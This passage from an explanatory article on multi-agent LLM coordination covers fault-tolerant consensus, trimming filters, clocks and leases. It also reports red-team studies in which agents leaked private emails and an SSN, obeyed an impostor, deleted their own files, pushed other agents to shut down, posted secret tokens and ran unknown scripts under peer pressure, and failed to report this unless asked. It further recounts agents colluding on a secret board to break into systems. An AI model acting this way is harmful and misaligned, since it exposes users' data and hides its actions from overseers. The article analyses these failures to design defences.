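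Protecting privacy makes it harder to decide which cars to trust. If each car always signed with the same key, anyone with a few receivers could track it, so cars switch between short-lived certificates. The US design gives each car about 20 certificates that are valid in the same week. Someone who extracted them could pose as about 20 cars, each with a valid signature. The checks for overlap and against the receiver's own sensors would then matter most.

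### Scoring the answer instead of the sender

LLM agents can do something similar when a message contains an answer they can check. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent grades its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It drops a fixed number of the lowest-graded answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. It ignores the sender's stated confidence. An earlier method weights answers by that confidence, which a liar can set to 100%.

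The researchers compared the two methods in teams of seven, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one liar that always claimed full confidence. When every agent could message every other, the stated-confidence method cut the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50% on maths problems and from 85% to 17% on commonsense questions. With their own grading, the strong agents went from 81% to 78% on maths and from 83% to 82% on commonsense. The weak agents, however, improved more on maths with the stated-confidence method, from 23% to 49%, than with their own grading, from 26% to 34%.

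The samples were small (100 maths problems and 30 commonsense questions), and every question had a definite right answer that the stronger agents could usually find. A coordinator has no comparable way to grade a report such as "the pump works". Grading also takes more computing. By Lee and colleagues' formula, seven agents need 49 model calls for three rounds, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

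### Six agents and twenty researchers

So far the receiver has followed a fixed rule. Most LLM agents in use today have no such rule and judge each request from the conversation. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six such agents email accounts, persistent memory, a shared Discord server and control of their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*). Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, the person it was meant to serve. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

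The agents trusted strangers a great deal, running commands and moving files for almost anyone whose request did not look harmful. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said time was short, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash handed over records of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but sent it unredacted when asked for the whole email containing it.

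Ash checked identity inconsistently. When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash checked the account's permanent user ID and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of its earlier suspicions, so it accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory and configuration files and give the impostor administrative access. The attacker had escaped a bad record without needing a new account. Storing the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but this fix would be harder for an agent that works across several platforms.

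Ash also kept relying on a document that had changed since Ash agreed to it. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied. Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and shared the link with another agent without being asked. Checking the document against a signature or a fixed copy of the text Ash had agreed to would have exposed the edits.

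In five other cases, the attack failed or the agents showed some caution of their own:

- An agent refused to broadcast a fake system update that would have told other agents to leak their identifiers. It decoded the hidden text, and also rejected the same instructions inside an image and more than a dozen attempts using fake authority tags.
- Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise.
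- Jarvis, which had disclosed the private emails, refused to alter them in storage, although it had the technical means.
- Two agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.
- Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same probing requests of both agents and warned Mira, which promised to stop complying.

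The last two are weaker successes than they look. Doug and Mira checked the owner's identity by asking the owner's Discord account, which was the account the email said was stolen. They then treated each other's agreement as confirmation, though both had relied on the same check. Shapira and colleagues could not find Mira's promise in its memory files, so the promise may not have lasted. Sharing warnings is useful, but it can also spread slander. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency about a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

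The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often, because the researchers were looking for single counterexamples and did not record every attempt that failed to produce one. They also gave the agents unusually wide powers and let untrusted people have direct access to the agents' chat channels, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. A careful owner would have prevented several of the failures.

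### Strangers who offer help for a secret

Most of the pressure in that study came from people. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network of thousands of LLM agents and found more privacy violations when social pressure continued over several turns than in a single exchange. The company AE Studio tested a more direct bargain, in which other agents offer help in return for a secret.

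A real incident inspired the test. OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a hard cybersecurity problem. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and broke into real systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it.

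TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports the main results of AE Studio's test. Coding agents running on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a secret token and had explicit instructions not to share it. A forum with 24 other agents had the solution, but to get help, an agent had to post its token and run an unknown installation script.

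| | Posted the secret token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with the swarm (181 trials) | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |

The gap is large, but the swarm may not account for all of it. Agents on an ordinary forum may leak less because nobody there demands a token, and neither press account of the test states whether agents on the ordinary forum faced the same demands. Agents were also more likely to run the script under threat: 34% ran it when the testers told them that failure would mean replacement by another agent, compared with 19% without the threat.

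Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaks. Price seems a poor explanation for this difference, although TechRadar connects the two, because GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2. Providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, so those two models lack complete scores.

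In 49 further runs, the instructions did not mention the forum, but agents still opened it in 80% of runs and signed up in 59%. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script. AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, recommends storing secrets where the agent cannot reach them. That protects the token even if the agent misjudges strangers, but it does not stop the agent from running the script. Preventing that calls for limits on what the agent may install.

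The agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, eight told the user without prompting, as did 15 of the 117 that ran the script. (These totals must include runs beyond the 181 swarm trials, since 15% of 181 is only about 27.) When the testers asked directly, all 43 admitted sharing the token and 109 of the 117 admitted running the script. An orchestrator could learn a lot by asking each worker after every job which secrets it shared and what outside code it ran. It would still need an independent log to catch workers like the eight that ran the script and didn't admit it.

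## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Even an agent with good trust estimates will sometimes work with a faulty partner, and a team often must agree on a decision before anyone knows which member is faulty. Suppose the relief team must set up at either the east camp or the west camp. The repair crew's pumps and the supply agent's trucks are useful only together, so the worst outcome is for them to go to different camps.

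Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) gave this problem its standard form in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some are traitors. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including telling different group members different things. It need not be malicious, since a failing computer can do the same. The group reaches consensus when all correctly working agents hold the same value or decision.

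In the relief team's version, the coordinator sends an order to the other agents, and any agent may be faulty, including the coordinator. A solution has to guarantee two things:

1. All correctly working receivers follow the same order.
2. If the coordinator works correctly, they follow the order it sent.

### Why three agents cannot agree when one lies

The coordinator sends "east" or "west" to the repair agent and the supply agent, which then tell each other what they received. Each agent knows who it is talking to, but nobody signs the messages. Consider three cases:

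| Case | Faulty agent | Order to repair agent | Order to supply agent | Repair agent reports | Supply agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supply agent | east | east | east | west (false) |
| B | Coordinator | east | west | east | west |
| C | Repair agent | west | west | east (false) | west |

In case A, the repair agent receives "east" from the coordinator and "west" from the supply agent. The coordinator is working correctly, so by the second condition the repair agent must go east. In case B, it receives the same two messages, so it must go east too.

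The supply agent is in the same position in cases B and C. It hears "west" from the coordinator and "east" from the repair agent. In case C it must go west, so it also goes west in case B. The two working agents in case B therefore end up at different camps, which breaks the first condition. More rounds of messages do not help if the liar keeps its story consistent. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such methods often go wrong, and cite a rigorous proof of this one.)

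With a fourth agent, the team can cope with one liar. The coordinator sends its order to the other three agents. Each forwards what it received to the other two, then follows the majority of its three values. If one of the three lies, the other two still hold at least two copies of the real order. If the coordinator lies, the other three honestly exchange what they received, so they all hold the same three values and reach the same majority.

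In general, N agents can cope with B faulty ones only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

The proof for larger groups builds on the case of three agents. Suppose some method let six agents reach agreement when two of them were faulty. Three agents could then use it by each simulating two of the six. If one of the three were faulty, at most two of the simulated agents would be faulty, so the method would still work. But three agents cannot reach agreement when one of them is faulty, so no such method exists for six agents either.

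Lamport and colleagues show that the bound still applies even if the agents only have to act within ten minutes of each other. Their method takes B + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone needs six messages for four agents with one fault, but 3,024 for ten agents with three.

### Signatures and missing links

Signatures let an agent tell the two cases apart. In case A, the supply agent cannot forge the coordinator's signature on a "west" order. In case B, the two receivers exchange their signed orders, find that the coordinator signed both, and follow the same default, such as staying where they are. Lamport and colleagues prove that with unforgeable signatures, the working agents can agree on an order no matter how many others are faulty.

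A secure connection is not enough for this, because the receiver cannot pass on proof of who sent the order. A2A leaves messages unsigned, so a team that uses it without adding signatures still needs 3B + 1 agents. Signed reports can still be false. If three of five agents lie about whether a bridge is safe, a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

So far every agent could message every other directly. If some links are missing, a message may have to pass through a liar. With two separate routes and one liar, the receiver may get two versions and cannot tell which is right, but a third route lets it accept the majority version. In general, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) explains that reliable exchange despite B liars requires 2B + 1 routes that share no intermediate agent. This condition is usually written as B < κ/2, where κ (the connectivity) is the smallest number of agents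 whose removal would split the network.

A hub-and-spoke network has a connectivity of 1, so it cannot guarantee agreement if even one agent is faulty, since that agent might be the hub. If agents sign their messages, the working agents only need to be able to reach each other through other working agents.

### When silence could mean anything

These methods assume that an agent can detect a missing message. In practice, the agent waits for an agreed time and then treats the message as missing, which requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered agents that have no clocks, no known limit on message delay, and no way to distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. They proved that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash,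 even when no agent lies and the network eventually delivers every message.

The proof, for a yes-or-no decision, has two steps. The first shows that some set of starting votes leaves the outcome open. If every set fixed the outcome, then changing the votes one agent at a time, from a set that leads to "no" to one that leads to "yes", would at some point flip the result by changing a single agent's vote. That is impossible, because the agent might crash before sending anything, and the others would then have to reach the same decision whichever way it would have voted.

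The second step shows that delays can keep the outcome undecided. The outcome cannot depend solely on when one agent receives one message, because the others must be able to decide without that agent in case it has crashed. Some order of deliveries can therefore postpone the decision forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that every possible run will finish, but it does not show that endless runs are likely, and a protocol can still ensure that agents never reach conflicting decisions. Fischer and colleagues point to two ways around the theorem: assuming some limits on timing, or accepting a decision with probability 1 instead of certainty. A third is to settle for approximate agreement. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) note in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* that agents can reach it by repeated averaging,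 even without limits on timing.

When the radio mast is down, the relief team therefore has to either wait indefinitely for the repair agent or set a time limit and sometimes mistake a slow agent for a failed one. A good limit is probably harder to choose for LLM agents, because the same agent may answer one message in seconds and work on another for an hour.

### Dropping the highest and lowest values

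Sometimes the agents have to agree on a number, such as how many centimetres the river is above its normal level. In one simple method, each agent repeatedly moves its value towards the average of the values it receives. This method fails if even one agent never changes its value, because all the others drift towards that value.

A trimming filter prevents this. Each agent sorts the values it has, drops the B highest and the B lowest, and averages the rest. Take five honest agents with readings of 20, 22, 24, 25 and 27, and two liars that both send 50:

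```
all values:     20  22  24  25  27  50  50    mean 31.1
after trimming:         24  25  27            mean 25.3
```

The honest readings alone have a mean of 23.6. The plain mean is higher than every honest reading, while the trimmed mean is close to the middle. Trimming always keeps the result within the honest range, because at most B values from liars can lie above the highest honest one, and dropping the top B values removes them. Dropping the bottom B values does the same at the low end.

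The liars can still influence the result within that range. If both send 27 instead of 50, the trimmed mean is again 25.3, and if both send 20, it is 22.0. No filter can detect this, because an agent that falsely reports 27 looks the same as an honest agent that measured 27. The team can limit the damage to the spread of its honest readings, and better sensors reduce that spread.

Liars may also send different values to different agents. If they send 50 to some and 0 to others, the first group gets 25.3 and the second gets 22.0. The agents' values are now at most 3.3 apart instead of 7, and further rounds bring them closer together.

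Missing links cause more trouble for this filter than for the earlier methods. For example, a network might have two groups of agents, with each agent linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Everyone in the first group starts at 0, and everyone in the second starts at 1. If each agent drops its highest and lowest values, it always discards the one value from the other group. The groups never agree, even though no agent sends false values and the network may have high connectivity.

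The filter relies on a property of the network called robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents that do not overlap, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. If no agent has more than B liars among its neighbours, a (2B + 1)-robust network is enough for agreement. In the example, each agent has only one neighbour outside its group, but coping with one liar would take three. The filter requires these extra links, but agents need only simple arithmetic and no map of the network.

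### When links change over time

Mobile agents such as drones and trucks gain and lose links as they move, but they can reach agreement without a robust network at every moment. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each agent stores the values it received from its neighbours over the last T steps and trims those. Agreement is then guaranteed if, in every window of T steps, the links that existed at any point combine to form a (2B + 1)-robust network.

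For example, a truck that meets one drone at noon, another at ten past and a third at twenty past can trim their three values as if it had received them all at once. A longer window includes more links but also older values. Old values are harmless if the agents are agreeing on a meeting point, but if they are tracking a rising river, the noon reading may be out of date.

If the links are too sparse even over a long window, part of the team may still be able to agree. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) gives an algorithm for teams in which leaders send a value for the rest to follow. It guarantees that some of the working followers reach the leaders' value in networks where the usual algorithms fail.

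### Language models playing the agreement game

The theorems show that suitable rules exist, but LLM agents usually have none and talk until they agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested how well this works. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round it saw the others' proposals, made its own with a short justification, and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two thirds had voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The game counted as a success if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

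In 600 games without any liars, only 41.6% succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Warning Qwen3-14B that there might be liars, when there were none, cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A fixed rule would have solved this version in one round, because all the agents see the same list and could each choose the lowest number.

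The researchers then added one to four liars to groups of eight honest agents using Qwen3-14B. The groups succeeded even less often, mostly because the games ran out of time. The liars seldom got the group to stop on a bad result. A stall is at least easy for the relief team to notice, but it may do as much harm as a wrong decision if people are waiting for water.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar game to 15 honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The liars tried to split the group, some pushing for low numbers and others for high ones. The Byzantine bound allows up to seven liars with that many honest agents, but the honest agents often failed to reach agreement when there were only two liars. The researchers then used software to remove the B highest and B lowest proposals before the model saw the rest. The table shows how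 often all honest agents agreed in ten trials per setting. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are.

| Temperature | 2 liars, no filter | 2 liars, filter | 4 liars, no filter | 4 liars, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

In the main experiment, with 30 trials per setting, the filter also brought agreement to about 100%. Giving the unfiltered agents 30 rounds instead of 10 did not reliably help. The filter still worked when the researchers set it for six liars but there were fewer or none. This matters because a real team would know only a rough upper limit on the number of liars.

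These results do not contradict the theory, which proves that a suitable rule exists, not that a prompted model will follow it. Ten trials are too few for exact percentages, though the gap is too large to be chance. A more serious limitation is that the liars did not know about the filter and pushed towards extreme values, which it removes. The filter kept working with more liars than the bound allows, but this mainly shows how weak the attack was. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that liars who stayed within the range of the honest agents' values could evade the filter. On a second network with fewer links, the agents mostly agreed without the filter, so it added little.

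### Plans and answers that cannot be sorted

Both experiments asked for a single number, but LLM agents mostly exchange plans and answers in prose, which have no highest or lowest value to drop. Each plan could be turned into a list of numbers, but trimming each number separately can produce a combination that nobody proposed, such as the smallest truck with the largest load. Avoiding this takes many more agents. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* gives a minimum of (B + 1)(d + 1) agents for lists of d numbers, where B is the number of liars. With one liar and three numbers per plan, the team would need at least eight agents. Software often represents the meaning of a text as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. With two liars and embeddings of 384 numbers, the team would need at least 1,155 agents.

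A better approach is to sort the answers by quality. In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent drops the answers it grades lowest. Because the method removes only low-graded answers, the network needs to be only (B + 1)-robust, which ensures that every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer and that the filter does not split the group. The receiver grades every remaining answer at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent.

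This also worked with a much stronger model. Four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem from a 2025 mathematics competition before exchanging messages. After six rounds with three liars, they got 93% right when they relied on their own grades of the answers, but only 10% when they weighted answers by the sender's stated confidence. Three liars among seven agents is more than the Byzantine bound allows, but the bound applies to agents that can only compare messages, and these agents could check the mathematics themselves.

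However, grading depends on the grader's judgment, so an agent that is confident in a wrong answer may discard the right ones. The lying agents in these tests also used only one tactic, sending a weak model's answers, and the researchers did not test changing networks or tasks with tools.

Another approach is to have the agents agree on a short verdict but not on their reasoning. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, two of them hostile, judge whether evidence supported a claim. With B hostile agents, their protocol commits to a verdict if at least 2B + 1 agents sign it and aborts otherwise. Here a verdict needed five signatures, so at least three signers had to be honest.

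They also tried to filter the reasoning by meaning, discarding explanations whose embeddings lay too far from the rest. This failed because the honest agents' explanations varied so much. The filter's limit was 0.65 radians from the centre, but a tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians away. In the subtler attacks, which kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning, 90% of the explanations fell within the limit. A stricter output format made the honest explanations about twenty times more alike without bringing the attacks any closer to them, so a filter could then separate the two. A team that wants to compare plans may therefore benefit more from a strict output format than from a better filter.

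Even a vote on verdicts can produce the wrong result if it ties. In one round, five honest agents chose "insufficient evidence" and three chose "support". The two hostile agents also chose "support", tying the vote at five each, and the protocol's fixed tie-breaking rule selected "support". The verdict that only a minority of honest agents had chosen won with a full set of valid signatures. Xu, Ounis and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. Requiring a lead of more than B votes would guarantee that any winning verdict was the one most honest agents favoured, but the protocol would abort more often.

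### Copies that fail together

All these bounds assume that at most B agents are faulty, which is doubtful if the agents are copies of one model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as incorrect but not hostile, and concludes that a majority vote among 2B + 1 agents can tolerate B such errors. That is correct as long as no more than B agents err at once, but if one copy misreads an ambiguous order, the others may well misread it the same way.

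Majority voting is much less effective when agents' errors share a cause. Suppose each of five agents is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all five at once, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time. If all the errors do, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent. Adding more copies would not help in the last two cases, because the shared errors would remain.

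Neither Berdoz and colleagues nor Anand and Pappas tested for shared errors, since they used the same model for every agent in a game, and Lee and colleagues used at most two models. To guard against shared errors, a team could mix models from different developers and count faults by model instead of by agent. Under the Byzantine bound, the team could tolerate the failure of any one model only if each model ran fewer than a third of the agents, which takes at least four models. This approach is similar to the advice to spread MIRROR's message routes over several providers, and it has the same weakness, since models from different developers may share training data and therefore some errors.

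Different models should also use different sources of evidence. Lamport and colleagues point out that an agreement method only ensures that all processors use the same input, and that an important input should come from several separate devices. If four different models all rely on the repair agent's report about a pump, they may all agree and be wrong. Checking a pressure sensor or calling a resident would help more than adding a fifth model.

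## Keeping plans current when the situation changes

A pressure sensor may correctly report that a pump is working a minute before the pump fails. To use the reading safely, an agent has to know how old it is and how quickly that kind of information goes out of date.

### How fast information goes stale

Suppose changes to some fact arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute. A report of age t is still current if no change has arrived since someone made it, which has probability

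P(current) = e^(−λt)

If a road's condition changes once every ten minutes on average, λ is 0.1 per minute. A two-minute-old report is then current with probability e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. If the report passes through four relays that take two minutes each, it is eight minutes old on arrival and the probability is about 0.45.

The relays therefore need to preserve the time of the original observation. If each relay instead stamped the report with the time it arrived, the last receiver would treat eight-minute-old information as two minutes old.

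Plans go stale faster than single reports because they depend on several facts. A delivery plan might rely on five roads whose conditions change independently, each once every ten minutes on average. If all five reports are two minutes old, the probability that all are still current is e^(−1), or about 0.37.

The formula assumes a steady rate of change. In a flood, roads tend to close in bursts, so a rate measured over a quiet week would make old reports look much more reliable than they are. For facts that can change back, the formula underestimates how reliable old reports are, since a report that a road is open becomes correct again if the road closes and then reopens.

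### Why no number of acknowledgements is enough

Frequent updates keep information fresh, but the sender may still not know whether an update arrived. Jim Gray formalised this difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first distributed computing problem to be proved unsolvable.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Unlike in the Byzantine generals problem, nobody lies.

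General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not attack without a confirmation. B sends one but doesn't know whether it arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A could confirm the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that adding more messages cannot fix this. Suppose some exchange did guarantee a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals always attack together, the other general must attack even if it never arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that no exchange with fewer delivered messages would work.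 An exchange with no messages cannot work either, because B would never hear of the plan.

The generals lack common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge, so no finite number of messages is enough.

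Reliable delivery doesn't guarantee common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives, either instantly or after exactly ε seconds, and the two agents have no shared clock. Halpern and Moses show that each further level of "I know that you know" then takes another ε seconds, so the agents never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels. The cause is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If the agents share a perfect clock, the sender can timestamp the message, and ε seconds later both agents have common knowledge that it was sent. Real clocks never agree perfectly, so strictly speaking real systems cannot attain common knowledge of anything new.

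### What practical systems settle for

Most tasks do not need perfect simultaneity, and a high probability of acting together can be enough. If the coordinator sends an order four times and each copy has an independent 10% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10,000. The coordinator can then go ahead without waiting for a reply. But losses are often not independent. If the radio mast is down, all four copies will probably be lost.

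Another substitute is to have everyone act within a short interval instead of at the same instant. Halpern and Moses compare this to a distributed database, whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times and so hold inconsistent records during a "window of vulnerability". A team can reduce the danger during its own window by choosing a first step that does little harm if only one agent takes it. For example, the supply agent could load the trucks and hold them at a crossroads until the repair crew is on its way.

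### Clocks, version numbers and expiring permissions

Messages can arrive in a different order from the one in which agents sent them, and an agent's clock may be wrong. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) introduced a way to order events without clocks that measure time. Each agent keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and follows three rules:

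1. Add 1 to the counter before each event, such as sending a message.
2. Attach the counter's value to every message.
3. On receiving a message, set the counter to 1 more than the larger of its own value and the message's.

Suppose the repair agent reports a burst main in a message numbered 7, and the coordinator sends a road order numbered 4. The supply agent receives both and can tell that the coordinator had not seen the report when it wrote the order, because seeing the report would have raised the coordinator's counter to at least 8. The supply agent therefore has good reason to ask whether the order still stands.

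An order with a higher number, such as 12, would not prove that the coordinator had seen the report, because a busy coordinator could reach that number without seeing it. Vector clocks solve this by keeping a separate counter for every agent, so the order would show how many of the repair agent's events the coordinator had heard about. Neither kind of clock measures age, so agents still need ordinary timestamps to tell how old information is.

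The relief team can apply the same idea to objectives by giving them version numbers. The morning order to repair the water network could be version 1 and the noon order to deliver bottled water version 2, and each task would be labeled with the version it serves. An agent that has seen version 2 can then refuse a version 1 task, even if the task arrives later. The ban on the river road should have its own record and version, so that replacing the objective does not erase the ban.

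Numbering is harder when authority changes hands. If the agency and the police can both issue road orders, each might produce a version 5. One solution is to number the handovers as well and compare those numbers first, so that any order from the police outranks every earlier order from the agency. An agent that has not heard of the handover will still obey the old authority, so the software that releases the trucks should also check the handover number, provided the police can reach that software.

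A lease is a permission that expires at a set time, so a coordinator can reassign a resource even when it cannot reach the agent holding it. Suppose the coordinator lends truck 3 to the repair agent until 12:30, and the link between them fails at 12:10. The coordinator cannot withdraw the permission, but if their clocks differ by at most one minute, it can safely give the truck to the supply agent at 12:31 without hearing from anyone. A shorter lease frees the truck sooner, but it needs more renewal messages and interrupts useful work whenever the link fails briefly. The lease's expiry does not bring back a truck that is already on the road, so the repair agent should not start a trip that would end after 12:30.

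The team also needs to decide in advance what each agent will do when it loses contact. It might carry on, finish its current job and stop, or return to the depot. If a correct action gains G, an outdated one costs L, and stopping costs nothing, carrying on is worthwhile only while

e^(−λt) > L / (G + L)

With λ = 0.1, the agent should stop after 6.9 minutes without news if an outdated action loses as much as a correct one gains, and after 2.9 minutes if it loses three times as much. These figures are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Whatever rule the agent follows, its teammates should know it. Pilots who lose radio contact in cloud, for example, follow published rules about their route and altitude, so controllers can predict where they will go and keep other aircraft away.

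### From issuing an update to acting on it

Even when a link works, a change of plan passes through several stages, and an agent can stop at any of them. In their simulation of a fictional relief operation, Strategic World, Kim and colleagues record these stages separately:

| Stage | What has happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | The official objective has changed | No agent has heard about it |
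| Received | The notice has reached an agent's input | The agent may not have understood it |
| Acknowledged | The agent has recorded the notice | Its own plan is still the old one |
| Adopted | The agent's plan has the new objective | Its teammates may not know |
| Passed on | The agent has sent a copy to a teammate | The copy may not have arrived |
| Acted upon | The agent has done some work for the new objective | It may go back to the old work |

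An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that an agent will change what it is doing. In the researchers' opening example, an agent replies "Understood" and then continues the repair. A disconnected teammate also continues, but it never received the notice, so it needs a message rather than the correction the first agent needs.

### Six kinds of change in Strategic World

The simulated team has three agents, each with a repair task, a delivery task and a duty that still applies if the objective changes. Each agent can take one action per time step, whether that is working, acknowledging a notice, adopting it or sending a copy to a teammate. Kim and colleagues first ran scripts with fixed rules. One script acknowledged a notice, adopted it and passed it on before working. A faster script sent copies to everyone first and put work ahead of acknowledgement. The table shows how often the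 team finished everything, with six timings for each kind of change.

| What changes | Acknowledge first, 18 steps | Acknowledge first, 36 steps | Tell others first, 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery replaces repair, and one agent gets the notice | 4/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| The objective changes, but old duties and a banned shortcut remain | 4/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| The regular route closes | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
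| A false notice claims human authority | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| One agent joins and another leaves | 0/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| One agent loses contact during the change and later reconnects | 4/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Total | 24/36 | 34/36 | 35/36 |

Membership changes caused the most trouble because the only agent with the new objective could leave before telling the others. The false notice was easier to handle than it would be in practice because the simulator labelled each notice as verified or unverified.

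Other scripts had deliberate faults. One acknowledged notices but never adopted them or passed them on, which led to 89 cases of obsolete work by agents that had already received the new objective. Another adopted the new objective but did not pass it on, which led to 375 cases of obsolete work by agents that had not received it. Because the faults were deliberate, these counts show that the simulation can distinguish the two problems, but they don't measure how often real agents have either one.

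Kim and colleagues then tried a language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Teams of three finished none of their nine runs, including three in which nothing changed. Since the model could not do the basic job, its failures after a change are poor evidence about coordination. It could acknowledge, adopt or pass on a notice when told to do only one of these. When told to do all three in order, it acknowledged the same notice three times.

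### A guard that sends notices first

To get a usable starting point, the researchers gave the model a list of its unfinished tasks and removed pointless actions from its choices. With this help, it completed the unchanged tasks. It also finished in one trial where the objective changed, but it started deliveries before telling both teammates about the change.

This suggested a simple guard. After the agent adopts a new objective, software removes ordinary work from its choices until the agent has sent the notice to every teammate. The model still has to choose to send the notice. Kim and colleagues fixed the guard and their measures in advance, then compared four versions in four new settings.

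| Version | Settings completed | Authorised work done | Notices received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that puts pending notices first | 4/4 | 39/39 | 12/12 |
| Same agent without the guard | 1/4 | 33/39 | 9/12 |
| General reminder to coordinate | 0/4 | 31/39 | 11/12 |
| Advice about routes | 0/4 | 33/39 | 11/12 |

In one setting, the agent without the guard sent its first notice one step earlier than the guarded agent, but one of its teammates did not receive the change before the deadline. Measuring only how soon each agent sent its first message would have wrongly made the unguarded agent look better.

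The rule is sensible and adds little overhead, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiment was very small, with one language model and two scripted teammates per team and four settings, all designed by the researchers. The guarded agent did better than the unguarded one in three settings and had the same outcome in the fourth. If the two were equally good, the guarded agent would win all three by luck one time in eight. The simulator also kept every accepted message until the receiver could collect it, which a real radio link would not do.

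### When to replan and when to wait

A team that receives a new objective still has to decide when to revise its detailed plan. It will follow outdated steps if it replans too rarely, but it may never finish any step if it replans too often. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that tries to replan only when a change affects the remaining steps.

A central language model writes a chain of actions for each agent in a single call. A chain can make an agent wait until a teammate starts or finishes a particular step, or until something in the environment meets a condition. Ordinary software enforces these waits without having to interpret a phrase like "go once the others are ready".

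Agents that wait for each other can deadlock. For example, a truck might wait for a crew to clear a road while the crew waits for the truck to bring its tools. SyncPlan draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for, and triggers replanning if the arrows form a loop. This check does not catch an agent waiting for a bridge that will never reopen, because no other agent is involved.

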